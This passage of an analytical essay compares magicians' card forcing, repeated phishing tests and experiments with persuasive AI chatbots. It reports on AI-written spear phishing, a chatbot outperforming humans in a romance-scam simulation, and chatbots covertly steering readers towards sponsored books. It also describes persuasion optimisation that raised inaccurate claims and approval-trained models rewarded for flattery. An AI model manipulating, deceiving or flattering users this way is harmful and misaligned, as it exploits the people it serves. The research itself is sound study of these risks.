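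| Position, "push a card" (Pailhès and Kuhn) | 60% | 25% | 47% |
| Position, "choose a card, and then push it" (Pailhès and Kuhn) | 36% | 25% | 15% |
| Words and gestures (Pailhès and Kuhn) | 18% | 2% | 16% |

Pailhès and Kuhn expected Brown's force to work better in person than on video, but found no significant difference. A performer's presence therefore does not always matter, and its absence may not explain why the riffle force was weaker on a screen.

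### What made the riffle force reliable

The spectators in all the live forces had agreed to take part, didn't care which card they got, and decided within seconds. These conditions helped, but they can't be sufficient for near-certain success, because the magician in the shopping mall had them too and his riffle worked on fewer than half of the people. Olson and colleagues think their own rate was higher because they showed the target card for a relatively long time.

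Pailhès, Rensink and Kuhn, in *A Psychologically Based Taxonomy of Magicians' Forcing Techniques*, note that a magician can riffle the deck so that the target is the only visible card. Someone who must name a card and has seen only one has no alternatives to choose from, so tastes and choice noise hardly matter, and the magician needs to know nothing about the person's brain. The magician also has no perturbation budget limiting how much the presentation can change. A framing experiment leaves both options and their outcomes in place, whereas this riffle in effect removes all the cards but one.

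Shalom and colleagues tested the effect of viewing time by showing 20 people films of riffles. Viewing time made no difference below 120 milliseconds. Between 120 and 200 milliseconds, a card's chance of being chosen rose almost tenfold, to about 10 percent, and people felt no less free. Cards visible for longer were chosen much more often, but people then reported that the magician had forced their choice. People were less suspicious in the live performance, rating their choices 0.13 on average on a scale from 0 (free) to 1 (forced), compared with 0.46 for the films.

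Forcing a card is also easier when the spectator doesn't care which one they get, because they have no reason to ask for a second look. Someone who badly wanted the ace of spades would notice that they hadn't seen it, and overcoming an opposed preference generally takes a much stronger influence.

The lack of time matters for a similar reason. According to *On the cognitive bases of illusionism*, magicians want fast, automatic responses and avoid giving spectators time to reflect. The position force offers some evidence that reflection weakens a force. When Pailhès and Kuhn told people to "choose a card, and then push it" instead of just telling them to push one, the share who took the target fell from 60 to 36 percent. People who took another card typically said they had first thought of taking the target but changed their minds. The exact wording may matter less than this drop suggests,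 because the instruction Kuhn and colleagues used in Beijing also contained the word "choose", and 66 percent of those who used their right hand still took the target.

A live performer can also watch the spectator and adjust. In the classic force, the magician times the deck's movement to the spectator's hand, but this closed-loop manipulation worked on only 55 percent of people. The riffle was much more reliable, even though it was over in half a second and left the magician almost no time to react. Adjustment can't explain the riffle's success rate, although it may help a magician prepare the situation or recover from a failure.

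Magicians also try to pick responsive spectators, and Shalom and colleagues say that experienced performers are good at this. Their own data provide no evidence that some people are generally easier to force. Eight of the 31 people fell for both forces, about as many as expected if the two outcomes were independent (31 × 0.45 × 0.55 ≈ 7.7). With so few people, only a strong tendency would have been detectable. In the computer experiment, personality questionnaires were also little help in predicting who would choose the target.

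### A second way to end the trick

The people in the shopping mall never saw a force fail. Whenever someone chose a different card, the magician used sleight of hand to produce that card. He then "guessed" another card and a number without using a force. None of the 31 people detected the sleight of hand, and they felt equally free whether or not a force had worked.

If a force works with probability $p$ and the alternative ending with probability $c$, the trick succeeds with probability

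$$1-(1-p)(1-c).$$

If the force fails, a magician can use an alternative ending. When that ending works 95 percent of the time, a trick using a riffle force with a 45 percent success rate works 97 percent of the time, and one using Brown's force, with an 18 percent success rate, works 96 percent of the time. Pure luck would give 95 percent, so the audience could hardly tell the three apart. A magician still has a reason to try the force first because, as Pailhès and colleagues point out, when a force works it is virtually impossible for the spectator to discover how the trick was done.

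The alternative ending lets the trick succeed even when the force fails and the spectator takes another card, because the magician only has to appear to have known which card it was. Since the magician doesn't announce the target beforehand, nobody else can count how often the force fails. Olson and colleagues fixed the target in advance and counted how often people named it, so their 98 percent is the success rate of the force itself.

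Many forces don't influence the decision. In the équivoque, or magician's choice, the magician puts two objects on the table and asks the spectator to touch one. If the spectator touches the object the magician wants them to have, they keep it. If they touch the other, the magician discards it, as if touching it meant rejecting it. *Would you be impressed*, which applies principles of magic to chatbots, describes a similar trick with the question "Which color is safe: red or black?" If the spectator says red, the red cards are safe from being discarded. If they say black, the black cards are safe from being picked. The spectator ends up with the red cards either way. Pailhès and Kuhn say in *Mind control trick* that with most forcing techniques, the spectator decides freely but the decision doesn't affect the outcome.

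Other manipulators can use an alternative ending only if more than one outcome suits them. A salesperson who earns the same commission on three products can encourage whichever one the customer prefers and will appear very persuasive. Someone who needs a vote for one candidate can't switch to another.

### Choices with something at stake

A person choosing a mortgage or a medical treatment can usually look at the options again the next day. To keep the advantage a magician has while riffling the cards, a manipulator would have to control what the person sees until the choice is final. Advice makes this harder, because a friend or a doctor may know of options the manipulator has hidden.

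Suppose a seller presents one of four offers so prominently that 98 percent of customers who don't look at the others accept it. If half of all customers compare the four offers, and a quarter of that half choose each one, the seller's success rate falls to about 62 percent (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.25). The presentation still works as well on customers who don't compare, so the success rate depends mainly on how many do.

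Pailhès and Kuhn say that some of the principles behind card forces also work when people have stronger preferences, for example about holiday destinations. They give no success rates for those cases, and people may scrutinize a holiday they choose in an experiment less than one they have to pay for.

The riffle force should carry over best to choices that matter to the manipulator but not to the person choosing. A saver may see no difference between two funds that track the same index, while the seller earns a higher commission on one. If the seller shows only that fund, the saver has little reason to ask about others. The saver could pay higher fees as a result, but would have no reason to resist without knowing about the difference.

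## Repeated phishing tests on the same employees

Phishing means sending messages that appear to come from a trusted source, to get people to click a link, open a file or give away a password. Many employers send the same staff harmless imitations month after month to see who falls for them, whereas a magician usually meets an audience only once, and its members have agreed to take part. Employees can become suspicious, learn from a mistake or warn a colleague, and much of this is usually absent from attacks on classifiers.

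Phishing tests also avoid a difficulty of the disease problem. Nobody can click a link in a message they did not receive, so the share of people who click is also the share whose behaviour the message changed.

### Eight messages to each employee

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, analysed a phishing test at a company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Over 15 months, 14,733 randomly chosen employees each received eight different messages at random times. They clicked on 5.67 percent of the messages, and 4.14 percent led them to do something more dangerous, such as submitting a password. Of these employees, 32.1 percent clicked at least once.

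Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of a university health system in San Diego. Each received one message a month for eight months, from a set of ten that varied in difficulty. A notice about an Outlook password fooled 1.8 percent of recipients, while one about vacation policy fooled 30.8 percent. The average across all messages was 12.7 percent, and 56 percent of the employees clicked at least once.

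A single message usually fails with a given person, but between a third and just over half of the staff fell for at least one of eight. An attacker who needs only one click from anybody can expect to succeed. Even at a click rate of 5.67 percent per message, the chance that at least one of 100 recipients clicks is 99.7 percent.

### People who click again

In the study by Lain and colleagues, 32.1 percent of employees clicked at least once. The formula for repeated tries would predict 37 percent if all employees were alike and their responses independent. The experiment's design explains part of the gap. A third of the employees saw the test messages without warnings above them and clicked on 10.1 percent of the messages, while the others saw warnings and clicked on about 3.5 percent. Calculating separately for these groups lowers the prediction to 35 percent.

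The gap is larger in the study by Ho and colleagues. The table's third column gives the prediction for identical employees who received the eight most widely sent messages and clicked on each at its measured rate, so it already accounts for differences in difficulty between messages. The last column gives the prediction if half of the employees clicked 1.7 times as often as average on every message and the other half 0.3 times as often.

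| Clicked on at least | Measured | Everyone alike | Two equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 message | 56% | 66% | 56% |
| 2 messages | 25.9% | 25% | 28% |
| 3 messages | 9.8% | 6% | 10% |
| 4 messages | 3.5% | 0.7% | 2.5% |

If all employees were equally likely to click, more people would click once and far fewer would click four times. Some employees received fewer than eight messages, which would lower the 66 percent to about 64. Missing messages can't explain why five times as many people as predicted clicked at least four times, but lasting differences between people can.

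Other mixtures would fit too, and real susceptibility presumably varies by degrees. But the two groups show roughly how much people differ, since one is nearly six times as likely as the other to click on any given message. The messages varied about as much as the people. The standard deviation of their click rates was about two-thirds of the average. An attacker might therefore gain about as much from finding the right message as from finding the right person.

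These differences may have little to do with gullibility. Lain and colleagues found that employees who mostly used one specialised program, such as shop staff, clicked more than either office workers or people who rarely used a computer. Someone who doesn't read their email will also seem resistant to phishing. The differences can persist even after training. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier study in which employees who had failed at least five tests in two years still failed more often than their colleagues after compulsory intensive training.

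Such differences also reduce the share of employees who ever click when tests are repeated. If the health system ran its eight-month programme twice more and nobody became more or less likely to click, about 80 percent would have clicked at least once under the two-group mixture, compared with 96 percent if everyone were equally likely to click.

### Noticing

An employee who doesn't click may have recognised the deception or may never have opened the message, and the company that Lain and colleagues studied didn't record which. Reports made with the company's button for suspicious email are clearer evidence, because employees must have noticed the messages they reported. They reported about 9 percent of the test messages. Office workers who used computers every day reported 22 percent, and the specialised users 7.6 percent.

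Warnings in the email program greatly reduced clicks. Employees who saw no warning clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times in an equally large group that saw a short warning above each test message. A more detailed warning, which listed reasons for suspicion, resulted in 1,289 clicks, not significantly fewer than the short one. However, the company put these warnings only on test messages, not on other suspicious email, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. Warnings that also appear on legitimate email might work less well.

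### Learning from a mistake

Ho and colleagues randomly divided employees into five groups. In four groups, employees who clicked saw one of several kinds of training page, while those in the fifth saw only an error message. The trained groups' click rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than the fifth group's, a small effect compared with the 29-point difference between the most and least successful messages. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, which may partly explain why the effect was so small. People who had completed an interactive lesson did better afterwards than those who had left one unfinished, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

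Training seems to have done harm at the company that Lain and colleagues studied. Half of the employees, chosen at random, saw a training page after a dangerous action. They clicked 3,593 times, while the other half clicked 3,087 times. In a later questionnaire, 43 percent of the respondents who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, which may explain the extra clicks.

Other experiments have had better results. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists a 2017 field experiment with 355 students and staff at a university, in which mindfulness training made people less susceptible to phishing than additional rule-based training or no training did. The test message came only ten days later, so the result provides little evidence of lasting protection.

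These experiments measure the added effect of training, but not what people learn from clicking by mistake. Someone who sees only an error page after clicking might still become suspicious. Checking whether people who clicked once click again doesn't measure this learning either, because those people were already more susceptible on average. A researcher would have to compare them with equally susceptible people who had not received the earlier message.

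### Reporting to others

A colleague's report can also protect employees who don't notice a phishing message, because security staff can then remove the other copies. Lain and colleagues found that about 10 percent of reports arrived within five minutes of the message and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour. They estimate that a message sent to 100 employees would produce 8 to 25 reports. If people report independently, the chance of at least one report is 57 to 93 percent in the first five minutes and at least 94 percent within half an hour.

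Employees kept reporting suspicious emails throughout the 15 months, and 68 percent of their reports were correct. In the last five months, their reports pointed to 252 real phishing campaigns totaling 28,830 messages. Lain and colleagues conclude that a company could use such reports to detect campaigns quickly, although they didn't measure how many clicks this would prevent.

Click rates from tests mostly don't reflect this defence. The company kept sending the same messages for months, even though employees were reporting them. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year-long test with more than 13,000 messages, scheduled so that employees would have little chance to warn one another. This schedule makes sense for measuring individuals, but a real attacker who sent everybody the same message would probably get fewer clicks than these rates suggest.

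The defence works best when many people receive similar messages. If every message is different, one employee's report helps less in finding the messages colleagues received. Writing a separate message for each person used to take too much work for a large campaign, but with AI systems it takes little work.

### Messages written by AI systems

In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 30 to 44 percent of recipients clicked on messages written by the language model GPT-4, compared with 69 to 79 percent for messages that people had written by an established method. A year later, the gap had apparently closed. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent one message each to 101 people, mostly from universities. Of the recipients, 12 percent clicked on an ordinary phishing message, 54 percent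 on a message by human experts, 54 percent on a message that an AI system had tailored to them, and 56 percent on an AI-tailored message that a person had checked.

With only about 25 people in each group, the 54 percent has a margin of error of roughly 19 points. The participants had also signed up for a study, named their field of work and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, so they had some reason to expect a message from a stranger about their work.

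In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) found much lower rates among 7,741 employees of a German university. Of the AI-tailored messages delivered, 10.4 percent got a click. (The paper gives 10.0 percent because it also counts undelivered messages.) The rate was 4.1 percent for a generic message written by a person and 3.7 percent for one written by an AI system. A researcher with phishing expertise wrote tailored messages to another 100 people, and 24 of the 99 who received one clicked.

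Among employees with public information online, AI-tailored messages were clicked nearly twice as often as generic ones. Czybik and colleagues report that tailoring almost triples the click rate, but most recipients of their generic messages had no such information and so couldn't have received a tailored one. Among the 600 employees who had public information but received a generic message, about 6 percent clicked. Knowing more about a person didn't help. The third of employees with the most public information clicked on 6.3 percent of the tailored messages, barely more than they clicked on generic ones.

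The university had warned its staff a week before the test, and the AI system used freely available models that were weaker than the best commercial ones. Both probably lowered the click rates. The researchers also had the messages bypass the spam filter, but this made little difference, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 messages in a trial. Human-written messages had a click rate of 24 percent, so better tailoring was possible with the same kind of information. Each person received only one message, so the study can't show how many would have yielded after more.

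### What the attacker learns

An attacker can also learn which messages people recognise and send different ones instead. Czybik and colleagues expect targeted phishing to remain a threat for this reason. Based on the health system's results, an attacker who tried each of the ten messages on a few hundred employees and sent the most successful one to the rest would raise the click rate from about 13 to 31 percent.

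But an attacker who practices on real employees also alerts the defenders. In the study by Lain and colleagues, employees reported 11,035 test messages and clicked on 6,680, so an attacker would have triggered more warnings than clicks. Someone who attacks a copy of a classifier can fail as often as necessary without alerting the defenders.

An attacker learns much more slowly about one particular person than about a group. A person who doesn't respond may have seen through the message, found it dull or never opened it. As with repeated choices between gambles, the attacker could need hundreds of attempts to tell which of two kinds of message works better on that person. A single mailing to a few hundred employees provides as much information about the group.

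None of the click rates above come from an attacker who adapted to each person. Lain and colleagues and Ho and colleagues used fixed sets of messages, and the AI experiments sent each person one message. *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025) describes phishing strategies that evolve over many rounds but tests them on simulated victims.

An attacker can learn more about a target from a conversation than from a click. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 22 people exchanged messages for seven days with two partners, as in the early stages of a romance scam. They believed that both partners were human, but one was an AI system. When the partners made a request, 46 percent of participants (about ten people) complied with the AI system's and 18 percent (about four) with the human's. Participants also trusted the AI system significantly more. Both partners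 could respond to what a participant wrote, so the difference doesn't show how much adapting to the person contributed.

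## Conversations with persuasive AI systems

The sender of a phishing message learns at most whether the recipient clicked. In a conversation, people explain their views, raise objections and show which arguments they accept, and the persuader can use all of this in the next reply. Chatbots based on large language models can hold such conversations with thousands of people at once, so researchers can now measure their average persuasive effect quite precisely.

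### How far a conversation moves opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot that argued for the statement, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, with about seven replies from the chatbot. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, people moved an average of 9.4 points towards the chatbot's position.

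Conversations with one model were 41 percent more persuasive than a single 200-word message from the same model, and conversations with another were 52 percent more persuasive. The chatbot's ability to react to the person may explain part of this difference, but the seven replies in a conversation also contain much more argument than one short message. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to show people equally long replies written for somebody else.

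Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders on ten policy questions. Nobody told participants whether they were chatting with a person or a program. The tournament used for the third row of the table had 1,154 entrants, and 87 of the best went on to face the AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the policy questions and spent about eight paid hours researching them. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

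| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Laypeople selected in a tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 12.9 |

The AI beat ordinary people by 8.2 points and elite debaters by 4.6. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared within a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made fewer factual claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12. Its advantage seems to come mostly from how much argument it can supply, and there is little sign that it understood individual participants better than the debaters did.

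The closest equivalent to an attack success rate in these experiments is the share of initial opponents who ended up supporting the statement. It was 48 percent with the AI and between 24 and 34 percent with the various groups of human persuaders. Some opponents would have crossed the midpoint of the scale anyway, because ratings vary from one occasion to the next. If the weakest human persuaders did no worse than a neutral chat, at most 24 percent would have crossed without persuasion, and the AI's arguments raised the share by at least 24 points, though about half of the opponents still did not change sides.

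### Petitions, donations and books

Most of these experiments measure opinions, but a manipulator usually wants people to do something. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had chatbots talk to people for about seven minutes about one of eight real petitions. They counted only people who went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and signed. The persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with conversations about a neutral topic. At least about one person in five in the second experiment therefore signed because of the conversation, by the same inequalities used for the disease problem.

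The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not those that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. These figures are imprecise because there were so few versions, and even the first experiment's results are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

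Telling the chatbot to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that combined all the strategies. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, and increased signing mainly among people who already supported it. This fits the random utility model, in which the same push changes more choices among people who are already close to switching.

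The gap between AI systems and professionals was larger for donations. In the last of the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, and a conversation with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

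Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested purchases by having 2,012 regular e-book readers each choose a book from a large catalogue. A program secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the participants who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent chose a sponsored book, not significantly more than the 20 percent expected by chance. Of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books, 61.2 percent chose one. By the scoring rule for classifiers, the chatbot changed half of the choices that would otherwise have gone to other books, assuming it turned nobody away from a sponsored one.

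Two features of the task made people easier to steer. One book in five was sponsored, so the chatbot could recommend whichever sponsored book best suited the reader. A publisher with only one title to sell would probably have had less success. The readers also didn't care much about their choice. When the experimenters offered them a dollar instead of the book, only 30 to 39 percent of each group kept the book.

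### What the researchers optimised

An attack on a classifier searches for the change that works best on that one classifier. These chatbots were also optimised a good deal, but nearly always for the average person.

The simplest method was to try several prompts and keep the best. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that chatbots moved people 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible and 10.6 points when told to use facts and evidence. Training a model with ten times as much computation added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model converses.

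Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. Training them to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations had no significant effect. Adding a reward model worked better. This second model was trained on 56,283 conversations to predict, from a conversation so far, how much a person's opinion would change. At each turn, the chatbot wrote 12 or 20 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for the openly available models but only about 0.6 for the leading commercial ones.

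A rough formula explains how this selection helps. If replies follow a bell curve in how persuasive they are, choosing the best-scoring of $n$ candidates gains about

$$\text{gain}=r\,m_n\,s,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the replies' true effects, $r$ is the correlation between predicted and true effects, and $m_n$ is the average height of the best of $n$ random draws, in standard deviations. The value of $m_n$ is 1.63 for 12 candidates, 1.87 for 20 and 3.24 for 1,000, so generating more candidates soon brings little benefit. A small $s$ could account for the weaker result with commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which leaves less to choose from.

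The reward model takes what the person has written as input, but it interprets this input based on other people's reactions. Its parameters stay fixed during the conversation, as the surrogate's did in the reward game. If an argument that usually works has no effect on one person, the model can take that person's objection into account but can't learn from the failure.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested two ways of training a model to persuade, with 835 readers of written arguments. Training a small model to imitate persuasive arguments made it more effective by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of arguments, in which one had changed readers' ratings more than the other, added almost nothing. The imitation result differs from that of Hackenburg and colleagues, perhaps because the small model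 had first been trained on conspiracy websites and had more room to improve. Both teams measured success by the average reactions of many readers or listeners.

Giving an AI assistant a list of psychological techniques doesn't necessarily make it more manipulative. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary financial or emotional problems and an assistant that sometimes had a hidden aim. In the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3 percent of cases when the assistant had only the hidden aim, and in 41.5 percent when it also had a list of manipulation techniques. The rate was 12.8 percent with an honest assistant. Comparing the manipulative assistants with the honest one somewhat overstates the effect of manipulation, because the honest assistant was helping people find the best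 option.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues picked out the 500 conversations with the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt. The average effect in these conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 overall, so optimising for the average person increased the effect by about 70 percent. It also made the chatbots less truthful. Nearly 30 percent of their claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive combinations, compared with 16 percent overall.

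### Knowing more about the person

Microtargeting means using data about individuals to choose or write messages for them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried three methods. They put a person's first rating and explanation into the chatbot's prompt, trained chatbots on conversations accompanied by such information, and gave the information to the reward model. The last two methods also used nine further details, such as age, education and party. On average, microtargeting added 0.43 points, with a margin of error of about 0.2, and no method added more than one point.

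The chatbots without personal data could still respond to everything the person wrote, so this small gain means that a profile adds little to what a conversation reveals, not that adapting to a person is useless. Phishing messages similarly didn't work better on employees with more information online.

Other evidence is mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 test of political microtargeting by Hackenburg and Helen Margetts as another large study that found little benefit over strong generic prompts. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) calls the benefit over strong generic messages uncertain. But Dalmiere and colleagues describe four studies by Sandra Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 participants in total, in which messages matched to people's preferences were more influential than unmatched ones.

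In a 2025 debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent had 81 percent higher odds of persuading them than a human debater without that information. The comparison changes both the debater and the information, so it doesn't show how much the information contributed. Research on personalisation is still limited. Only one of the studies reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly tested personalisation, and most used a single message or encounter.

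Tailoring may add little because people mostly respond to the same arguments, or because age and party poorly predict how they differ. Even if individual differences are large, a good model of the average person can achieve most of what a perfect model of the individual could. Suppose that half of the variance in how a reply affects someone comes from qualities that work on everybody, and half from that person's particular reaction. A perfect model of the average then has a correlation of $\sqrt{0.5}=0.71$ with the effect on the individual. By the formula for choosing among replies, it achieves 71 percent of the gain from perfect knowledge of the individual. The remaining 29 percent may be worth having, but obtaining it would require observing the person.

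### What optimising against one person would take

A manipulator would need a measurable outcome, many comparable trials, quick feedback after each one, and a target that doesn't change to optimise a conversation against one person the way an attacker optimises an image. An attack on a fixed classifier has all of these. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so a twenty-step gradient attack receives 61,440 exact measurements of how the loss would respond to a change in a pixel value. The images designed for monkeys' neurons typically took 5,000 steps on the fitted model.

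In the 2025 experiments, the chatbot replied about seven times per conversation, and the researchers measured the person's opinion once before and once after. The person's messages contain hints about which arguments are working, but people may agree out of politeness or stop objecting because they are tired. A chatbot could ask for a new rating after every reply, but this would reveal its purpose, and people who have stated an opinion tend to stick to it.

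Researchers cannot exactly repeat a conversation with the same person, because the person will already have heard the arguments. If the second conversation is on a new topic, a different result might be due to the topic.

If none of this mattered, and one person's rating varied between occasions with a standard deviation of 10 points, the change from the first rating to the second would have a standard deviation of about 14 points from noise alone. The fact-based prompt beat the basic one by 2.3 points on average. A manipulator would need about 600 conversations with each prompt to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large in one person, at the usual 5 percent significance level. At nine minutes each, the 1,200 conversations would take 180 hours.

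The number of conversations needed falls quickly if a person responds much more strongly to one style than to another. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 31 conversations with each style, or a little over nine hours in total. Someone who uses an assistant every day could easily talk to it that much in a few months. The difficulty would then be observing the outcome, although developers already record whether users approve of individual replies and train models on that data.

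Some researchers avoid the shortage of feedback by replacing the person with a program. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) trains a persuader on simulated users because conversations with real people are expensive to collect and cover too few kinds of reaction. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) uses a language model as the target. The persuader gets a reward after each turn if the probabilities that this model assigns to different answers about its beliefs have moved in the right direction.

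This gives the persuader a score for every reply, which no live person supplies. But the simulated person is only a surrogate. The adversary in the reward game lost 6.4 percentage points when it moved from its surrogate to real players, even though those players had only two possible actions. People in an open conversation can differ from a simulation in many more ways.

### Heart rate and pupil size

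Sensors could provide feedback that people don't give in words. Wei, Qu and colleagues tested this with 24 people who wore a virtual-reality headset with a heart-rate sensor and cameras pointed at the eyes. Each person had four spoken conversations with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received figures for how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn. Participants didn't know about this until halfway through the session.

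In 25 of 47 conversations with sensing, people moved at least one point towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale, compared with 12 of 46 without it. Three conversations didn't count because the person started out neutral. The average difference was 0.57 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.06 to 1.07, so the effect could be substantial or close to nothing.

Something other than the signals may have caused the effect. The chatbot with sensing was also instructed to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its reply, while the chatbot without sensing was not. It also used fewer questions and more plain statements with sensing, which could have made it more persuasive regardless of what the sensors measured.

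A preliminary test provides some evidence that the signals mattered. Judges who compared replies recognised that the chatbot had adapted to emotion in 99.6 percent of cases when it had both the signals and the instruction, and in 15.1 percent when it had the instruction alone. But the judges rated how the replies looked, and a reply can look sensitive to emotion without responding to the person's real state. Giving the chatbot the same instruction with another person's heart rate would be a better control.

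The chatbot gave about 6.5 replies per conversation. For each reply, it received one figure for heart rate and one for each pupil, or about 20 numbers per conversation, not counting resting values. These could help it detect that something had affected the person, but not whether the person was persuaded, annoyed or concentrating, since all three can change heart rate and pupil size.

### Telling people about the persuasion

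People who know that a chatbot is trying to influence them might resist it. Salvi and colleagues tested this in the book experiment by warning one group and labelling the sponsored books. In another group, the chatbot had instructions to hide its intentions. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

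| Condition | Sponsored book chosen | Other choices changed | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | (baseline) | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 6% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 50% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 43% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuades and hides its intent | 40.7% | 24% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels lowered the rate by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. With groups of this size, the true reduction could be anything from nothing to about 12 points. Labels might help somewhat, but they left most of the effect in place.

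Only 22.3 percent of people noticed any bias when the chatbot persuaded openly, and 14.6 percent did when it hid its intent. Hiding the intent also lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 20 percentage points. If noticing was unrelated to the choice of book, about 48 percent of people chose a sponsored book without noticing any bias when the chatbot persuaded openly, and about 35 percent did when it hid its intent. In this task, therefore, a seller would have gained nothing by hiding the intent unless being noticed carried a heavy penalty.

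Sabour and colleagues found a similar disadvantage to more elaborate manipulation. In the financial problems, 13.2 percent of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the assistant had only a hidden aim, compared with 28.9 percent when it also used the listed techniques. Adding the techniques did not lead to more switches to a harmful option, although it increased the assistant's effect on how people rated the options.

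Learning the truth afterwards changed few decisions about the books. The share of people who preferred their book to a dollar fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups with a persuading chatbot. In the headset experiment, Wei, Qu and colleagues found that people rated the chatbot as less persuasive after learning about the sensors, but their opinions moved towards its position about as much as before. People were always told about the sensors halfway through, so the effect of being told can't be separated from the effect of having already had two conversations.

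### Months later

Much of the effect on opinions fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants after five to ten months, and 2,782 people rated the policy statements again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

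Fading doesn't matter to a manipulator who needs a single signature or sale and gets it during the conversation. Someone who wants to influence a vote would have to time the conversation shortly before the election or repeat it. Suppose a monthly conversation added 10 points each time, and 40 percent of the accumulated shift survived from one month to the next. The shift would level off at about 17 points just after each conversation and 7 points just before the next. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first, which is doubtful if the person has already heard the best arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

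## Language models trained on users' approval

The chatbots in most of those experiments had instructions to persuade. A chatbot can also learn to influence people without such instructions if its developer trains it on users' approval. Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, and users' ratings give the developer a free and often useful sign of whether the reply helped.

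In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a program scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. If the score is the user's approval, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_u(y)\right],\qquad y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid u),$$

where $u$ is everything the model has been told about a user and their request, $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $y$ is its reply and $r_u(y)$ is that user's rating. The formula ignores the reason for the rating. A correct answer, a compliment and a false assurance that the user can't check all count the same if they earn the same approval. The best reply may also differ from one user to the next.

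The developer optimises the model that writes the messages, and its users are the target, as the classifier is in an adversarial attack, even though nobody set out to manipulate the users.

### Simulated users

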